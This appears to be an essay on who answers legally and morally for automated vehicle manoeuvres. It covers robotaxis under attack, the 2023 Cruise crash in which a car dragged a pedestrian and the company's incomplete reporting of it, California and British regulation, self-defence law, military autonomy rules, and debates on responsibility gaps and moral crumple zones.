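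*New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*, from San Francisco's transport authority (SFCTA), lists fines of up to $10,000 for each car that blocks emergency vehicles for more than 30 minutes after officials request a technician. The law mainly covers cars that obstruct firefighters and police, and it does not give passengers an override or a right to have the car moved.

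An older California law may help passengers more. Since 1 July 2026, after both San Francisco attacks, it has required companies to answer calls from emergency officials, including dispatchers, within 30 seconds. A passenger who dials 911 could therefore ask the dispatcher to call the company and order the car to move.

It is less clear whether the company must then be able to move the car. The law requires the company's remote operator to be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it "or" make it move as the official directs, and a company might argue that one of these is enough. Emergency workers have also complained of very long waits on Waymo's existing hotline. Even so, this approach would leave the decision to someone who is trained for emergencies and has no commercial interest in it, and it needs no new technology beyond a way to move the car slowly.

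As of December 2026, Waymo does not appear to have announced any change to its policy of keeping the car stopped while an attacker stands beside it. Fulop stopped using the service for a time after the attack and said he would avoid it at night unless the policy changed.

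## Who answers for an automated emergency manoeuvre: the Cruise case and the law since

Waymo's cars stayed still while men attacked them. A robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors company, made the opposite mistake in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, when it hit a woman, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Nobody had attacked the car and it had no passengers, but the case is unusually well documented, both in how the automated emergency manoeuvre hurt her and in what Cruise had to answer for.

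### Seven seconds

The woman was crossing against the signal and had stopped in the lane next to the robotaxi's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan hit her at about 22 mph, threw her into the robotaxi's path and fled. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, reconstructed the events in a partly redacted review that Cruise (2024) released along with a report by its lawyers:

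| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, when the car is about 6.6 metres from the point of impact |
| −0.25 | The software orders braking and steering |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over |
| 5.8 | It detects a mismatch between its wheels and begins to stop |
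| 8.8 | It comes to rest, about 20 feet further on |

To avoid her completely, the software would have had to order braking the instant she landed. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman, the safety expert who proposed a crisis team for trapped passengers, puts more weight on the seconds before that in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). The car more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be gone in time. Nearly five seconds before impact, it predicted converging paths for the Nissan and the woman, but the software did not account for a possible collision between them. Koopman's criticism is persuasive, since a driver can slow down for a pedestrian stranded in the next lane without foreseeing exactly what will happen.

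The second movement is much harder to excuse. After a collision, the software could make an emergency stop or, if the collision seemed less severe, pull over to the outermost lane. The laser sensors used to locate the impact detected only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car, recorded a side impact and selected the pull-over. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software moved the car to find a better place to stop. The car would probably have stayed still if the software had correctly identified either the impact or the lane.

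At this stage the system needed to locate the woman, and better recognition of pedestrians would not have helped. The software was no longer tracking her as a person, but Exponent found that this made no difference, because after a collision the system treats every unidentified object as a possible person unless it is a vehicle or something similarly large.

The car was trying to reach a minimal risk condition, which California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip should not continue. The definition covers the danger of another vehicle hitting a stationary robotaxi, but not the danger to someone underneath it. As Koopman notes, the risk in a "minimal risk condition" need not be minimal. The Cruise car had come to a stable stop but moved off again a twentieth of a second later. Its programming allowed it to travel up to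 100 feet to find a stopping place, and it stopped after 20 only because the woman's body was interfering with a wheel.

Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already moving. They could have seen the problem if the car had waited. Koopman suspects that Cruise designed the car to move quickly because the public had criticised robotaxis for blocking traffic. Pulling over at once may well be right after most collisions, but it can still be a bad rule if the exceptions are serious enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one collision in 500 leaves someone under the car, and that moving then causes a grave injury. If waiting 30 seconds for a human leads to an equally grave crash after one collision in 50,000, moving at once causes grave harm 100 times as often.

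During an attack, someone is more likely to be in the sensors' blind area, because attackers climb on cars, hold their bumpers and may fall beneath them. But waiting is also more dangerous, because it leaves the passengers exposed to the attack.

### What Cruise was punished for

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew the car had dragged the woman. In meetings with regulators that day, Cruise staff played or tried to play a video that showed the dragging, but their internet connections kept failing. In most of the meetings, nobody mentioned the dragging. Cruise also continued to tell reporters that the car had come to a "complete stop" after hitting the woman.

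California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 vehicles to change how they responded to collisions. Its chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs, and the company laid off 24 per cent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). General Motors cut Cruise's annual budget by $1 billion. Cruise never regained its permit to operate without a human driver in California, and in December 2024 General Motors left the robotaxi business, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition (ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis*).

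Mathews (2024) reported in *GM-owned Cruise reached a more than $8M settlement with pedestrian* that the injured woman received between $8 million and $12 million. The federal penalties were much smaller, and both concerned Cruise's reporting of the crash, not the manoeuvre. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) imposed a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports. Cruise paid another $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

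Cruise's own lawyers concluded in January 2024 that the evidence did not establish any intention to mislead regulators. Ten months later, the company accepted responsibility for providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the federal investigation. The admission deserves more weight than the lawyers' conclusion, which Cruise had a strong interest in defending. In the criminal agreement, prosecutors charged only the company, although they took into account that the employees it held responsible had left.

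Companies now have a strong reason to report such accidents fully, but the case did little to settle when a car should move after hitting someone. The recall came closest to settling this, because it corrected the rule the car followed after a collision.

### California and Britain since the crash

Before July 2026, California police had nobody to ticket when they saw a driverless car break a traffic law. They can now issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). The notice goes to the manufacturer because only the manufacturer can correct the car's behaviour, a DMV official explains in the Los Angeles Times report *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

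The notice carries no fixed penalty. The manufacturer must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer thought the car might injure someone. Police need not send the DMV a copy, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), so the regulator depends on the company to report itself, which is a surprising weakness after the Cruise case.

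The DMV's new powers matter more. Under the old rules, it could only suspend or revoke a company's permit, which it rarely did because the step was so drastic. Now it can also reduce a company's fleet, limit where and when its cars operate, or require a person on board. If a car dragged someone again, the DMV could order the company to keep its cars still after collisions, or to put safety drivers in them, without shutting down the business.

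These rules still encourage companies to keep their cars stationary during an attack. A manufacturer can receive a notice if its car runs a red light to escape, but a car that waits for its attackers to leave probably breaks no traffic law. Companies must report an immobilised car only if someone has to retrieve it or drive it away. Doug Fulop's taxi eventually left by itself, so the company would probably not have to report the six minutes he was stuck.

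Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company to take responsibility in advance for how each authorised vehicle drives. A person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, and a licensed operator oversees vehicles that have no such person. The regulator can fine companies or restrict their vehicles. Giving the regulator false safety information or withholding safety information is a crime, and a nominated manager can also be prosecuted for it. Under a 2018 law, the insurer pays people injured by a car that was driving itself, then recovers the money from whoever was at fault.

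The Act's safety principles must aim to make vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A useful question for a car under attack is therefore whether such a driver would have stayed. Most of the scheme is not yet operating. In June 2025 the government brought forward pilots of driverless passenger services to spring 2026 and planned to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027.

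### A car that flees its attackers

The Autopian's *Waymo Incident That Trapped Harassed Passengers In Car* raises the question of whether the legal standards for human self-defence can apply to a robotaxi. In a hypothetical case, a robotaxi carrying two passengers is stopped at a traffic light at night when two men smash a window and one starts to climb in, threatening to kill the passengers. The car reverses away at 8 mph. In one version it breaks an attacker's leg, and in another it hits a cyclist it had not detected.

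A human driver would have a good defence for the broken leg. American law generally allows a driver to use proportionate force if they reasonably believe it is necessary to prevent imminent unlawful violence. Driving at a person can count as deadly force, which the law allows only against a threat of death or serious injury. A man climbing through a window and making death threats probably poses such a threat, but one who has given up and is walking away does not.

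A California appeal court accepted in *People v. Mathews* (1979) that self-defence can excuse an accidental injury to a bystander, such as the cyclist, who has threatened nobody. If the cyclist sued, the driver could argue that people in a sudden emergency need not choose as well as people with time to think. A New York court applied that principle in *Cordas v. Peerless Transportation* (1941) to a taxi driver who jumped out of the moving cab after an armed robber climbed in. The cab mounted the pavement and hit a mother and her two children, but the court found that the driver had not been negligent.

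Necessity is a separate defence, for someone who causes harm to avoid a greater one. It can justify the act, but the person may still have to pay for the damage. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation* (1910), a crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a storm, and the ship battered the dock. Minnesota's highest court thought the crew had acted prudently but made the shipowner pay for the damage. The same reasoning would let a court find the car's escape justified and still order compensation for the cyclist.

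These defences fit a manufacturer badly. The emergency rule excuses people who had no time to reflect, but the engineers had months to do so. Self-defence depends on what someone believed at the moment of danger, and the company's staff may not have known about the attack until it was over.

California's courts have also dealt harshly with force set up in advance. In *People v. Ceballos* (1974), a man had rigged a pistol to fire when anyone opened his garage door, and it shot a teenager in the face. The state's Supreme Court upheld his conviction, reasoning that a person on the spot might realise that deadly force was unnecessary, whereas such devices are "without mercy or discretion". A robotaxi differs in that it is designed to escape rather than wound, protects people instead of property, and can brake for someone in its path. But the court's objection would still apply to some extent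 to a car that cannot distinguish an attacker from a pedestrian.

The manufacturer's best defence is probably that the design was reasonable. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), California's Supreme Court held that a manufacturer can defend a product by proving that the benefits of its design outweigh the risks. A company could show that its escape rule prevents more injuries than it causes across all trips. That might defeat the cyclist's claim as well as the attacker's, although a jury may not like that the company accepted some injuries to cyclists in advance. The test could also expose a company to liability if its cars never flee and a passenger proves that a safe escape rule was feasible.

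Several states passed laws in 2021 to protect drivers who injure people during riots or protests:

| State | Who can use the protection | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma | The vehicle's operator, against criminal and civil liability | The operator was fleeing a riot, reasonably believed this necessary for self-protection, took due care and did not mean to injure anyone |
| Iowa | The driver, against civil liability | The driver took due care, and the injured person was protesting, rioting or being disorderly while blocking traffic |
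| Florida | Any defendant in a civil claim | The injured person was taking part in a riot |

Oklahoma and Florida define a riot as involving at least three people, so neither law would have covered the attacks on Fulop and Sherman Watson, even if they had happened there. The Oklahoma, Florida and Iowa laws don't protect a company that injures an uninvolved cyclist. In Oklahoma and Iowa, a manufacturer would also have to persuade a court that it, or its software, was the operator or driver. Florida's law doesn't have that requirement and could plausibly protect a manufacturer, although its legislators had human drivers in mind.

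A company could strengthen its legal position by having a remote employee watch the attack and authorise the escape. A person would then have judged the danger as it happened, in line with the law of self-defence. But that employee might also take the blame for a manoeuvre that the software chose and carried out.

### Military vehicles

The US Department of Defense's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, last reissued in January 2023. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. An agent that only dodges missiles does not meet this definition because it neither selects nor engages targets. The directive also excludes unarmed platforms and autonomous systems that are not weapons.

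A purely evasive manoeuvre therefore seems to fall outside the directive, even aboard an armed fighter, as long as the agent cannot fire. If the agent could also shoot back at the launcher, the directive would apply, though it exempts from its senior-level review some supervised systems that defend crewed vehicles against sudden attacks. An evasive agent can still kill by steering into a wingman's aircraft, but the main checks on it are ordinary flight testing and the department's general principles for AI. Those principles, adopted in 2020, call for people to be able to disengage a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Have Remy crews could do so, though a real missile might leave them too little time.

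If such an agent killed the wingman, the family would find it hard to sue anyone. Under *Feres v. United States* (1950), service members cannot sue the government for injuries connected with their service. The manufacturer could rely on *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine helicopter copilot who drowned after a crash, allegedly because he could not open the escape hatch. The Supreme Court protected military contractors from claims over a design if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the contractor had warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

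The first condition is hard to apply to a learned agent. The government can approve its reward, training limits and test results, but nobody specifies the manoeuvres. A court might decide that approving the finished agent is enough, or that there was no precise design to approve. The warning condition can also discourage testing, because a contractor that tests less will know of fewer dangers to disclose.

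US law also limits liability for harm caused in combat. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Some of the families sued the US government and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis combat system, which was later used aboard the Gettysburg. A federal appeals court rejected the claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992) because they arose from combat. Courts have since disagreed about how far this protects contractors.

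Commanders rarely face personal lawsuits for acts within their duties, because federal law generally makes the government the defendant. They can still lose their posts, or face a court-martial for neglecting their duty. The law of war's rule that commanders answer for subordinates' crimes they should have prevented does not cover an accidental collision during an escape, because the collision is not a war crime and software is not a subordinate. A commander could still be guilty of neglect for sending up an agent known to ignore wingmen, but probably not for an unlucky accident after relying on sound tests.

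### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

In his 2004 paper *The Responsibility Gap*, Andreas Matthias named the fear that nobody will be responsible for what a machine does. He argued that people are responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control its behaviour. The makers and operators of a machine that learns lose some of that ability, so blaming them becomes unfair, and the machine itself cannot be held responsible.

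Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). If an autonomous weapon commits an atrocity, he argued, the programmer could not have foreseen it, the commander did not control it, and punishing a machine is meaningless. Since a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

The dragging in San Francisco fits this theory poorly. Some of Cruise's software was learned, including the part that predicted the woman's path. But people decided that the car should pull over after a side impact without waiting for remote staff, and someone mislabelled the map or failed to catch the error. Blame is hard to divide because many people each contributed a little, but people could have foreseen all of it.

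Niu and colleagues' missile-evasion agent is a better candidate, because nobody chose its individual turns. But its designers chose a reward that ignores the strain on the pilot, and gave it no information about wingmen or its own height, so they could not call a collision with a wingman unforeseeable. A real gap would remain if a thoroughly tested agent failed in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed. Even then, a court can make someone pay who was not at fault, as happened to the shipowner in Minnesota. Compensation does not answer Sparrow, who wants somebody to bear moral responsibility for a death, but his argument concerns machines that choose whom to kill. A death during an evasive manoeuvre is closer to one caused by brake failure, and people do not usually consider driving unethical even though brakes occasionally fail without anyone being at fault.

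The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried about the opposite problem, that people would find someone to blame too easily. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argued that the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for an automated system's failure and so protect the system and its makers, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots stalled the aircraft. She thought accounts of the accident concentrated on the pilots' errors and neglected how automation had shaped them.

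The death of Elaine Herzberg partly supports this argument. In March 2018 an Uber test car hit Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but failed to classify her correctly. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving and relied on a safety operator, who was looking at a phone. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and was sentenced. Some of the blame was fair, because an attentive operator could have done a good deal in those seconds. But the investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture, and prosecutors did not charge the company.

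Cruise had nobody in the car to blame, and its remote staff connected too late. Its executives at first concentrated on publicising the Nissan driver's role. Their account was accurate but incomplete, and the police considered that driver most at fault, though they also cited the injured woman. The consequences still fell mainly on the company and its managers. Removing the human operator may therefore make blame fairer, but it can also make the car less safe. Koopman thinks a safety driver could have prevented the dragging.

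The fairest way to assign blame is by how much time, information and authority each person had. A pilot who regains control of a jet two seconds before a missile arrives should bear very little blame for what follows, even if the manual makes the pilot ultimately responsible. More of the blame should fall on the people who decided that two seconds was enough time for the pilot to take over.

### The records an investigator needs

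Investigators can apply that test only if the records survive. Within minutes of the crash, the Cruise car sent the company a 14-second video that ended before the car dragged the pedestrian. Police gave up the chance to impound the car in exchange for a copy of that video. The full video lasted 45 seconds and had no sound, although one remote worker recalled hearing the bumps. Cruise's lawyers could not later establish which video the DMV had seen, or which employees had opened the photographs of the scene.

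For an automated manoeuvre, and especially one made under attack, an investigator needs several kinds of record:

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| What was around the vehicle? | Raw camera, laser, radar and sound recordings, from well before the manoeuvre until the vehicle finally stops |
| Why did the software act? | The exact software and map versions, the objects it was tracking, its estimate of the threat, and the other responses it considered |
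| Could a person have stopped it? | Every alert, message and control input with its time, and what the person could see at that moment |
| Was it really an attack? | Passengers' calls, recordings from inside the vehicle, and evidence from witnesses or other vehicles |
| What did the company know afterwards? | Unedited originals, and a log of who viewed, copied or changed them |

Investigators need raw recordings because a spoofed sensor can leave a coherent log of a threat that never existed. For a learned agent, they also need a copy of the trained network and all its inputs. They can then replay the event and change one input at a time to find out what caused the manoeuvre.

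California's DMV can now request video and data on speed, distance, braking and steering when it reviews a notice of noncompliance. Federal crash reports must cover what happened before, during and after the crash. But the company still holds most of the evidence. Watson could not get Waymo's video of the attack on him, and Cruise's regulators depended on the company for evidence while it was trying to protect its reputation. Requiring companies to send a sealed copy of the evidence to an independent body soon after any serious incident would address much of this problem. Military investigators can also have trouble getting evidence, because the best of it may be in a jet at the bottom of the sea.
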